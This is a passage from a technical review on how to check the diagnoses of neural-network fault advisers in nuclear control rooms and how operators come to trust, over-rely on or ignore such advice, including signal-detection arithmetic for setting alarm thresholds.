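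Another cross-check uses evidence that the network never received. Attieh and colleagues describe a 1993 system by Ohga and Seki in which an expert system compared the network's diagnosis with valve positions and pump status, and confirmed it only if they matched. Attieh and colleagues considered the system slow, and its database grew with each new plant configuration. Cheon and Chang, also in 1993, gave the equipment status and alarms to the network as inputs. This removes the need for a rule base, but that evidence can then no longer serve as an independent check.

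D'Souza had planned to show the result of the comparison as a traffic light, with green for "accept", orange for "accept with caution" and red for "reject". The plant operators D'Souza consulted did not want this and preferred not to see any diagnosis that needed double-checking. This was a consultation during design, not an experiment, so it does not show whether hiding such diagnoses leads to better decisions. Hiding them also deprives the crew of a possible fault to check first.

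### Checking the sensors

D'Souza also tested the adviser on corrupted data from a simulated rod drop. It gave no output when random numbers replaced the readings, or when a single channel read zero or twice its true value. D'Souza calls this failing safe, but describes the robustness tests overall as inconclusive. Giving no output is safer than giving a wrong diagnosis, but a crew looking at a blank screen could not tell whether a sensor had failed, the plant was healthy, the fault was unfamiliar or the software had crashed.

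A separate check on the readings can remove that ambiguity. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes one for an advisory system that would help operators respond to hydrogen leaks while a ship refuels. An "input guard" checks the format, range and integrity of each signal before it reaches the networks. Another component detects inputs outside the range of conditions in the training data. The system could therefore give different warnings for a broken sensor and an unfamiliar situation. An independent shutdown system closes the valves if gas reaches a dangerous level, whatever the networks predict.

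A range check catches a dead or wildly wrong sensor, but misses a gauge that drifts slowly through plausible values. Comparing several instruments that measure the same quantity would catch many such cases. This comparison would not have helped with the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which correctly showed that the command to close had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed.

Another approach is to train the classifier to recognize failed sensors. *Fault Detection and Isolation of a Pressurized Water Reactor* treats sensor faults as separate classes, alongside faults in valves and other actuators, and includes cases where both occur together. The classifier can then identify a sensor fault. But this extends the fixed list of faults it can recognize, and with hundreds of sensors that can each stick, drift or fail completely, a designer could not simulate every combination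 with every plant fault.

### Checking the reasons for a diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis may also be detectable from the readings that produced it. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, use relevance scores, which measure how much each input variable contributed to the network's diagnosis. They assume that these scores follow a consistent pattern for each fault when the diagnosis is right and deviate from it when the diagnosis is wrong.

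Shin and Lee simulated 15 abnormal states of a pressurised water reactor, including a leaking steam generator tube and a faulty pressurizer spray valve, with 49 runs of each. Each run recorded 391 variables every second for a minute. The diagnostic network was the same type as the one Lee and colleagues built for the APR-1400. Shin and Lee added 1% random noise to half of the training runs. For the test, they simulated another 735 runs of the same 15 states and added 5% noise.

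The second classifier, a set of decision trees, takes the relevance scores as its input. Shin and Lee train it on examples from the diagnostic network's two highest-scoring faults in each case. They calculate the relevance scores for the top fault and label them with that fault, then calculate the scores for the runner-up and label them "misdiagnosis". They use half as many misdiagnosis examples as fault examples. The classifier learns which scores are normal for each fault and which are typical of a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In use, its output either supports the network's diagnosis or marks it as untrustworthy.

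The noise reduced the diagnostic network's accuracy on the test cases to 85.76%, with 5,755 wrong diagnoses. The second classifier flagged 5,068 of these (88.06%) and classified the other 687 as trustworthy. It also flagged 3.15% of the correct diagnoses, or roughly 1,100 cases. How likely a flagged diagnosis is to be wrong depends on the network's error rate in the plant, which may be far from the 14% in this test.

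These are good results for this kind of error, but the test covered a narrow range. Every test run contained one of the 15 states from training, so the 88% does not apply to unfamiliar faults. The mistakes probably came mostly from noise spread across all the readings, which is unlike the failure of one sensor. The cases are also not fully independent, because each run supplied 55 of them, one second apart.

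It is also unclear what the second classifier has learned. Relevance scores depend on the readings themselves, so it may simply be making another diagnosis, and may catch errors because two different classifiers often disagree when one of them is wrong. That would still be useful, but a designer could then get the same benefit from a second ordinary classifier, without calculating relevance scores. Shin and Lee do not compare their detector with such a classifier, or with the simplest alternative of flagging every diagnosis whose top softmax score is low, so their results do not show that the method works because it checks the reasons for a diagnosis.

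In a related paper, *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee say that the aim is to let operators judge for themselves when the model is wrong. A verdict of "untrustworthy" only partly supports this aim, because it gives the crew reason to doubt the diagnosis but does not suggest another fault to consider or identify the cause of the error.

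### Ensembles, dropout sampling and recalibration

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, each from different random starting weights. The designer gives them all the same readings and compares their answers. The networks tend to agree on cases close to the training data, where the examples constrain their answers, and to disagree elsewhere.

In the hydrogen adviser, Flehmig and colleagues use an ensemble of networks to estimate the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of readings. The estimate is the average of the networks' answers, and their spread indicates how unreliable it may be. For leaks of 0.03 to 1.27 grams a second, the average error was 0.052 grams a second. They correctly call the spread a heuristic, because a given amount of disagreement doesn't correspond to a known error rate. Networks trained on the same simulated data can also agree on a wrong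 answer. D'Souza proposed, but did not build, a system that trains three networks on separate data and accepts a diagnosis when two of them agree. This would reduce the risk of shared mistakes.

Training and running several networks takes time, so dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with only one. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, a common way to stop it memorising its examples. Normally all the units work once training is over. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025), a review, explains that dropout sampling keeps switching units off during use as well. Passing the same readings through the network many times then gives slightly different answers, and their spread is used as a measure of uncertainty. *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Long-term Prediction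 Model for Fault Conditions* (2024) runs a network 100 times in this way to forecast how plant variables will develop after a fault.

Dropout sampling may be most useful for faults in their early stages. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) applied it to industrial chillers and found that the spread of its predictions hinted at developing faults that an ordinary network missed. The evidence is less favourable for unfamiliar accidents. In *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, distance to the training data separated familiar from unfamiliar accidents better than either dropout sampling or the top softmax score.

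Recalibration corrects the confidence reported with a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis itself. In a common version, the designer divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step, choosing the constant so that reported confidence matches how often the network is right on cases kept out of training. If the network is overconfident and the best constant is 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in the top fault falls from 84% to 63%.

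This method takes little effort, and it shows doubt when two faults look alike, because the record will contain cases where the network confused them. It cannot help with a fault that never appeared in the record, and it becomes unreliable if the mix of faults in the plant differs from the mix used to choose the constant.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of candidate faults, long enough to contain the true one at a rate the designer chooses. For a classifier with softmax outputs, a simple version works like this:

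1. Collect cases that played no part in training, say 99 of them, and for each one subtract the score of the true fault from one. The result is small when the network gave the true fault a high score.
2. Sort the 99 results and, for a 95% rate, take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, list every fault whose score is at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

Scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 then give a list of one fault, while 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 give a list of two. Raising the rate to 99% requires using the largest of the 99 results. If that is 0.97, every fault with a score of at least 0.03 is listed, and both lists grow to three. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes this as hedging, because greater certainty requires a longer list.

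Such a list suits faults that look alike. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies the method to the electrical circuits that detect trains on a railway, where different failures produce similar signals in their early stages. It argues that naming the two most likely failures at 99% confidence is more useful to maintenance staff than an uncertain diagnosis of just one. A control room crew that saw "pump trip or leak" could immediately check the pump current and the surge tank level.

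The stated rate is an average over many cases and does not apply separately to each list or each fault. A method that lists the true fault 95% of the time overall may do so 99% of the time for common faults and much less often for a rare one. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which combines conformal prediction with recalibrated classifiers for a space launcher, adds that reliability may fall when new data differ greatly from the calibration cases.

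In the preprint *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi measured how misleading such a figure can be. The data came from a laboratory rig with four components, each in one of three or four conditions, giving 144 possible system states. Bùi gave each component its own list at 95%. All four lists were right together in only about 82% of operating cycles, and all four stayed right for ten cycles in a row only about half the time. A plant adviser that updates its list every second raises the same problem, because a 95% rate at each moment does not mean the true fault will stay on the list throughout a transient.

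Bùi then calibrated the lists for all four components over ten cycles together. This brought the rate back to about 95%, but the lists became much longer. They allowed an average of 14 of the 144 states with one type of classifier and 104 with another, which is too many to guide anyone. When Bùi applied the shorter lists to cycles in which the rig had not yet settled, the rate fell from 95% to 83%. Transients in a control room are also unsettled, so a designer would have to calibrate on transients rather than on steady operation.

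The method can fail completely on an unfamiliar fault, because the list can contain only faults from training and may name a single wrong one. Sometimes no fault scores high enough and the list is empty. Bùi sensibly recommends escalating the case when this happens, but a list that isn't empty is no evidence that the plant state is familiar.

### Matching the check to the cause

The table lists each check against the three causes of error. Only some entries are based on tests, mainly those for SCOPE, D'Souza's corrupted readings, and the hot-leg and cold-leg breaks. The others follow from how the methods work.

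| Check | Unfamiliar plant state | Failed sensor | Look-alike faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data (Bartal and colleagues, SCOPE) | Catches many, but can miss slow ones | May catch it, but reports an unfamiliar state | Misses them |
| One network per fault (Attieh and colleagues) | Possible, but untested | Untested | Revealed them during training |
| Rerun in a simulator (D'Souza) | Catches it if the compared variables differ | Catches it only if it affects the diagnosis or a compared variable | Catches them only if the compared variables differ |
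| Check on sensor signals (Flehmig and colleagues) | Misses it | Catches dead or out-of-range sensors, misses slow drift | Misses them |
| Check on reasons (Shin and Lee) | Untested | Tested only with random noise | May flag them, but names no alternative |
| Ensemble or dropout sampling | Catches it if the answers diverge | Catches it if the answers diverge | Often shows a split |
| Recalibration | Misses it | Misses it | Lowers the reported confidence |
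| Conformal prediction | Misses it, unless the list is empty | Misses it, unless the list is empty | Lists both faults |

Some methods give the same answer, "unknown", for different reasons that the crew needs to tell apart. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of faults in rolling bearings, labels a case "unknown" if it is too far from every known fault, or if the second-nearest fault is less than about 3.3 times as far away as the nearest. The second rule makes sense for the bearings, because the unknown cases there were combinations of known faults and could well fall between them. In a control room, the diagnosis for a case that lies between a leak and a pump trip should name both, because "unknown" would leave out that information.

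A designer who wants separate warnings can run several checks in sequence. The sensor check has to come first, because a false reading can make a familiar fault look unfamiliar. The distance check comes next, and only cases that pass it should go on to conformal prediction, whose stated rate assumes that each case resembles the calibration data. The designer should calibrate this last step only on cases that have passed the earlier checks, because filtering changes the mix of cases that reach it.

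Each added check also withholds some correct diagnoses. If three checks each independently reject 5% of correct diagnoses, the crew loses about 14% of them.

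## How operators come to rely on advice, or to ignore it

Psychologists were studying how people decide whether to rely on automation before anyone built a neural network for a nuclear plant. Most of their experiments used automation that controls equipment, as an autopilot does, so the results must be adapted somewhat before they apply to a system that only gives advice.

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which may not match their trust. An operator may distrust an adviser but follow it because there is no time for anything else, or trust it but be too busy to look at it.

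### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments with a simulated dairy. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two of them in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and repeated the work twice in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

Raw milk flowed into a main vat, and a pump sent it through a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85°C went to the output vat. Cooler milk returned to the main vat, and hotter milk went to waste. Participants tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, because an empty vat shut the plant down. They controlled the heating by hand, but they could either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to an automatic controller. The share of time they spent in automatic mode measured their reliance. After each run, they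 marked on a 100-millimetre line how much they trusted the pump.

The experimenters introduced faults in the pump and in its display. The pump delivered the requested rate, ran 10% too fast, or varied randomly around the request. Separately, the display showed the true rate, a rate 10% too high, or a randomly varying one. Combining these conditions gave nine versions of the plant. Participants knew that equipment problems might occur but not which version they had.

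Muir and Moray tested six engineering students, whose trust in the automation fell at any sign of its incompetence, even one that made no difference to the plant's output. Random errors lowered trust more than constant ones because, according to Lee and See, people can learn to allow for a predictable fault.

In both of Jieun Lee's repetitions, the fault that reduced output most, a pump running 10% too fast, had no clear effect on overall trust. The randomly varying display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 in the first repetition. In the second, it also lowered trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69, although the display did not affect how the pump worked. Only nine and ten participants remained in the two analyses, so they are weak evidence that the fast pump has no effect on trust. But if people judge a fault adviser in the same way, they could lose trust in a diagnosis that flickers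 before settling on the right answer and continue to trust a steady wrong one.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee (1992) followed trust over time in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised. Lee used a similar plant with three automatic controllers and gave them temporary or continuous faults. A fault affected trust over several runs.

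Lee and See describe the pattern with a first-order differential equation, in which trust changes at a rate proportional to its distance from its eventual level. Suppose a brief fault lowers trust in the controller by 40 points, and people regain half of the remaining loss in each good run. The loss shrinks to 20 points, then 10, then 5. Most of the recovery comes early, but some distrust remains after the controller is working again. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until people understood the fault and learned to work around it.

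In one of the experiments, trust never returned to its old level. Lee and See suggest that people who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller at work, so they had little chance to notice that it had improved. Improvement should be easier to notice in a system that only gives advice, because its diagnosis appears on the screen whether or not the crew follows it, and they can compare it later with the fault that maintenance staff find.

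However, participants in the dairy study could revise their opinion over many runs, whereas a control room crew may see only a few real transients a year. The crew would have to learn most of what it knows about the network's reliability from simulator exercises. If those exercises use the same simulated faults as the network's training data, the crew will see the network at its best and overestimate its reliability.

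Trust also depends on the order of good and bad experiences. According to Lee and See, people trust and use automation less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves, while trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines. If a plant gives crews an adviser that engineers are still correcting, the crews may ignore the finished version. If the adviser is reliable from the start, crews may keep trusting it after it becomes less reliable, for example because sensors drift or the plant replaces equipment.

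Designers have no safe minimum accuracy to aim for. Studies in Lee and See's review found that trust dropped sharply once reliability fell below 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system. Trust also depended on the consequences of an error and whether people could foresee it.

### Trust compared with the operator's own confidence

John Lee also asked people how confident they were in controlling the plant by hand. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeded that confidence, and manual control otherwise. Trust alone did not predict when they would use the automatic controllers. A model that combined trust, confidence and each person's general preference for one mode accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use. Some of that fit probably reflects habit, because models of this type also use earlier values, and people tend to stay in the mode they are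 already using.

Other studies in Lee and See's review support the comparison. When a navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar city. But operators' confidence in themselves can be misplaced. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

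The newer evidence is weaker. In Jieun Lee's second repetition, participants whose trust in the pump exceeded their confidence in operating it spent 31% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 25% for those whose confidence exceeded their trust. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from repeated ratings by ten people.

Operators who don't rely on the adviser have to diagnose the fault themselves. An operator who has handled many tripped pumps in training will probably reject a diagnosis that conflicts with their own, even when the adviser is right. The same operator will be much readier to accept the adviser's diagnosis of a fault they have never seen. This is dangerous because the faults that crews rarely practise may also be missing from the network's training data. The crew would then rely on the adviser most when its diagnoses are least reliable,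 unless a check for unfamiliar plant states gives a warning.

### What operators base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. For a fault adviser, performance is its record, such as having named the right procedure in 46 of the last 50 simulator exercises. Process is how it reaches a diagnosis and whether that method suits the present situation. A crew might know that the network compares current readings with patterns learned from simulated faults that all began at full power. Purpose is what the designers built it for, perhaps to choose among abnormal procedures but not to recognise severe accidents.

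Trust with only one of these supports is fragile. If a crew knows only that the adviser has a good record, a wrong diagnosis during startup lowers their trust in all its diagnoses. A crew that also knows the adviser was trained on full-power data can see why the error happened, and has no reason to doubt the adviser at full power. Information about process is the hardest to provide for a neural network, because people can't interpret its weights. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes give better results overall, because people can tell when to trust it.

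Researchers disagree about what people base their trust on first. Muir expected people to judge first whether a machine was predictable, then whether it was dependable, and only later to develop faith that it would cope with new situations. Her experiments with Moray, published in 1996, found the reverse order. In Jieun Lee's first repetition, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout, and in the second it was the best at three of four points. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt to repeat the 1996 work and records it as failed. Long, Lee and colleagues tried again for that reason in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2020).

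These samples of six to ten people were too small for a regression to reliably separate ratings of qualities as similar as "dependable" and "predictable", so none of them could settle the question. Lee and See's explanation is more useful to a designer. They argue that trust develops in no fixed order and grows from whatever information people have. New users have no experience of the adviser's performance, so they start from what they learn from the manual, the instructor and their colleagues.

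Colleagues may strongly influence how much an operator trusts advice in a control room. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled the effect. A story about one bad diagnosis could similarly affect operators' trust as it passes from shift to shift. The dairy experiments tested people working alone, and in 2004 Lee and See knew of no research on how trust develops in a group that shares responsibility for automation. Even a supervisor who never looks at the adviser's screen has to judge whether the operator reading it out trusts the adviser too much.

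### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also describe calibration, the match between a person's trust and the automation's real capability. An operator who expects an adviser to be right nine times in ten trusts it too much if it is right only six times in ten.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update raises the adviser's accuracy from 60% to 95% and the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor.

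Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. An operator whose trust has functional specificity might accept the adviser's diagnoses about pumps but check those about leaks. If that trust also has temporal specificity, the operator would trust the adviser less while a pressure sensor is broken, and more again after the repair.

An operator's trust can match a network's average accuracy but be badly wrong for particular faults. Suppose a network diagnoses pump faults and small leaks equally often, and is right in 95% of its pump diagnoses and 55% of its leak diagnoses. An operator who gives every diagnosis 75% trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the leak diagnoses too much and the pump diagnoses too little. A display that shows only overall accuracy encourages this mistake.

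People can trust some functions of a system more than others if they have the information to tell them apart. In the dairy, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently. An adviser that presents all its diagnoses on one screen, in one format, gives the crew less reason to judge its functions separately. Showing its track record for each type of fault would help them do so.

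### Misuse, disuse and the failure to check

In a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for about 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

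Operators can rely too much on an adviser in two ways. Complacency is checking automation too rarely, and automation bias is deferring to it even when other evidence contradicts it. If the adviser reports a tripped pump, a complacent operator accepts this without looking at the pump current. A biased operator sees that the current is normal but decides that the meter must be wrong. The two problems need different remedies, because making the current easier to find helps only the complacent operator.

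People monitor automation less often when they trust it, as they did in John Lee's fourth experiment. They then miss some of its errors, so their trust keeps growing.

Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitoring highly reliable automation while doing several other tasks were poor at detecting its failures. In another study, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of the failures. The findings were the same when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare failures, to check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent failures explained the poor results. Control room operators also have competing tasks during a transient, and automation that is usually right.

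Experts do no better, because in most of their experience the automation has worked. If an adviser is wrong once in a hundred diagnoses, an operator who checks every one will confirm the answer 99 times for each error caught, and every check takes time from other work. Moray has argued that monitoring which balances the time spent checking against the chance of failure can be optimal, even though it misses some failures. On this view, telling operators to be more vigilant achieves little unless the designer also makes checking quicker. Higher stakes justify more checking, but a crew that has learned to skip checks during harmless disturbances may also skip them during a dangerous one.

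Personality tests would not identify the people at risk of relying too much on automation. In one experiment in Lee and See's review, participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of the automation's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instructions prevent them. Some more specific training has worked better. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after learning in which situations the aids were reliable. In a flight simulation, people who took over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing its later failures. A plant could try similar training by having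 crews diagnose faults without the adviser in some exercises, and by including exercises in which it gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

An obvious way to restore trust in automation is to explain why it errs. Dzindolet and colleagues tested this in 2003 with students who used an automated aid to search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable one unless they had been told why it might err. Those who had been told trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

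The result should warn designers, because the explanation seems to have led people to excuse the errors without helping them to recognise them. For a fault adviser, "the network sometimes confuses similar faults" would be this kind of explanation. "The network often mistakes small leaks for pump trips in the first thirty seconds" is more useful, because the crew then knows when to check. Lee and See report that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. They also report that pilots divided their attention more sensibly between a flight-path predictor and the raw data once they knew the predictor was imperfect.

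### Why more trust is the wrong goal

People's stated trust does not reliably predict what they will do. In Jieun Lee's first repetition, the correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In the second, it was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. John Lee may have made much better predictions because he followed changes over time and allowed for individual preferences. One person's use of automation can rise and fall with their trust even if another person with identical ratings always prefers manual control.

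Dzindolet and colleagues also found that feedback about an aid's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) cite this finding in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of methods for influencing trust, and conclude that designers should calibrate behaviour instead of trust. Lee and See instead want trust itself to match capability, though neither pair would accept simply trying to increase it.

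Much engineering work still treats trust as something to gain. One of Shin and Lee's papers on relevance scores has "establishing operator trust" in its title, although the method is meant to help operators notice when the network is wrong. Jieun Lee likewise offers findings to designers who want to "gain and establish" users' trust.

The earlier example shows how this aim can do harm. The adviser correctly diagnoses 95% of pump faults and 55% of small leaks. Suppose the crew alone would correctly diagnose 70% of each.

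| How the crew uses the adviser | Pump faults right | Small leaks right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows it always | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Follows it on pump faults only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A display that persuades the third crew to trust the adviser more would lower the crew's accuracy from 82.5% to 75%. Trust ratings would rise, so anyone who judged the display by those ratings would consider it a success. The same display would help the first crew, who would gain five percentage points by following every diagnosis. That gain is the best argument for trying to raise trust, and a serious one in an industry that trains its operators to verify everything. But designers can tell which kind of crew they have only by counting how often operators accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones.

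A display can also easily raise trust without making the advice any better. Lee and See cite experiments in which people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A polished diagram of the plant with the supposedly broken pump highlighted might likewise make operators trust the diagnosis more, whether or not it is correct.

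*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) comes closer to the right goal. In its experiment, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a particular condition that participants were not told about. Some groups first studied information about the satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, which the control groups never saw. All groups then examined the proposed trajectory and decided before the recommendation appeared.

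The groups that had the background information made better decisions, both before and after the recommendation, and were better at recognising where the AI failed. This benefit may have come from seeing the context first, as Srivastava and colleagues argue, or simply from knowing more, since no group received the same information after the recommendation. The 180 participants were also members of the public with no time limit. Still, the result suggests that operators need to understand the state of the plant independently of the diagnosis to catch its errors.

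### Evidence from newer AI systems

Few of these findings have a direct counterpart in recent research on AI. For *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026), Fike, Wang and Bashir searched in November 2025 for experiments and surveys on trust in AI advice where a mistake could do harm. They closely compared six, published between 2021 and 2024. The subjects included ChatGPT users and people in simulated decision tasks, but no control room operators.

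Two of the six studies modestly support the older finding of a gap between stated trust and behaviour. Klingbeil and colleagues ran the only study of the six that deliberately introduced AI errors. Trust declined modestly and reliance declined even less, so people went on following bad advice. Fahnenstich and colleagues found that higher risk reduced people's stated trust in AI more than their actual reliance on it. A crew may therefore say it has become wary of an adviser while continuing to follow it.

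There is much less evidence that trust recovers slowly over many runs. Fike and colleagues found little measurement of how people adjust after errors, and none of the six studies formally compared reliance with the system's accuracy over time. The studies also did not examine the balance between trust and the operator's own confidence, or complacency among people with several tasks at once. Fike and colleagues did not attempt a complete survey, so relevant experiments may exist elsewhere. For these effects, designers of neural-network advisers still rely mainly on evidence from autopilots, simple decision aids and a simulated dairy.

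## Setting the point at which the adviser speaks

An adviser needs a threshold for how much evidence it must have before it announces a fault, and a second threshold if it also marks some diagnoses as doubtful. Raising the first threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. The right setting also depends on how often faults occur in the plant and how operators react to each kind of error, so tests of the network alone are not enough to choose it.

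### Hits, misses and predictive values

In signal detection theory, when a fault is present, an announcement is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no fault, an announcement is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives an example with 100 events, 40 of which contain a real problem. The alarm sounds in 32 of those 40, a hit rate of 80%, and in 24 of the other 60, a false alarm rate of 40%. An operator who hears the alarm needs the positive predictive value rather than these rates. This is the chance that the problem is real, which is 57% here (32 of 56 alarms). The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct, which is 82% (36 of 44).

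Sensitivity is how well the alarm distinguishes a fault from normal operation. The usual measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence score with a fault and the average without one, in units of the scores' spread. A d′ of 0 is no better than chance, and Schuler describes 5 as nearly perfect. Designers can raise d′ only with a better network or better instruments, because moving the threshold reduces missed faults only by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

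### Why most announcements can be false

Bayes' rule connects the network's error rates with the predictive value:

share of announcements that are real = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of the network's checks in which a fault is present. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, the hit rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is 0.1%. A million checks then include 100 with a fault, and the adviser announces 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks, so only about 9% of its announcements (99 of roughly 1,099) are correct.

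At one check a minute, 10,000 checks take about a week, so the crew would get ten false announcements and about one real one each week. A better hit rate would barely help, because even a perfect one would catch only one more fault in every 100. If faults were rarer, at 1 in 100,000 checks, only about 1% of announcements would be real.

This imaginary network has a d′ of about 5.4, so poor sensitivity is not causing the trouble. The table shows the effect of moving the network's threshold, assuming that the evidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for faults and one for normal operation.

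| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Faults missed, of 100 | False alarms in a million checks | Announcements that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | fewer than 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95.5% | 4 or 5 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 87.5% | 12 or 13 | 10 | 90% |

Going from the second row to the third adds three or four missed faults and removes 900 false alarms. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve this far from the average, so a designer would have to build such a table from recorded cases.

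Counting cases like this is also the better way to explain predictive values to a crew. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which 48 physicians had to work out how likely a positive test result was to be right. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts.

### From the laboratory to the plant

The same arithmetic applies to flags on doubtful diagnoses, where the condition to detect is a wrong diagnosis. The detector that Shin and Lee built from relevance scores flagged 88.06% of wrong diagnoses and 3.15% of right ones. In their test, 14.24% of all diagnoses were wrong. At these rates, 10,000 diagnoses would include 1,424 wrong ones, of which the detector would flag 1,254, and 8,576 right ones, of which it would flag 270. About 82% of the flagged diagnoses would therefore be wrong, compared with about 2% of the unflagged ones.

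If only 100 of 10,000 diagnoses (1%) are wrong, the detector flags 88 of the wrong ones and 312 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 22% of the flags are then justified, although the detector is unchanged. If the network makes more errors in the plant than in the laboratory, a larger share of the flags will be justified, but an unflagged diagnosis will also be more likely to be wrong.

| Diagnoses that are wrong | Flags that are justified | Unflagged diagnoses that are wrong |
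|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 14.24% | 82% | 2% |
| 30% | 92% | 5% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is wrong by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is about 28. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 28 to 99, a 22% chance that the diagnosis is wrong. A laboratory can measure the detector's ratio but not the starting odds, which depend on the plant. Even the ratio may not carry over to errors with causes other than the noise added in that test.

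A designer can measure the false alarm rate for announcements using recordings of normal operation from the real plant, which are plentiful. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the designer needs about 300,000 independent checks without a false alarm, which is about seven months of recordings at one check a minute. The designer still has to estimate the hit rate mostly from simulated faults.

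### When an announcement is worth checking

An alarm with a low predictive value can still be useful. In the first example, an announcement raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11. Under a rule that Yang proposed and Schuler describes, the operator should check if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of checking divided by the potential gain, which is the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss. Above an upper limit, checking wastes time, but this limit matters less in a control room where crews verify everything.

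If a check takes two minutes of an operator's attention and catching a fault is worth ten hours of it, the limit is 2 ÷ 600, or about 0.3%. By this rule, the crew should check every announcement even at the lowest threshold in the table, where 1% of announcements are real.

But the rule treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out any effect of one false alarm on how the crew responds to the next. It also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. At the lowest threshold, the crew would get about 14 false alarms a day, and checking them would take time from other work.

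### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguishes two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, which Meyer uses in a narrower sense than usual, is not acting while the alarm is silent, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. A rational operator who gets many false alarms should comply less but keep relying on silence. If the alarm misses faults instead, the operator should keep complying but rely less on silence and watch the raw data.

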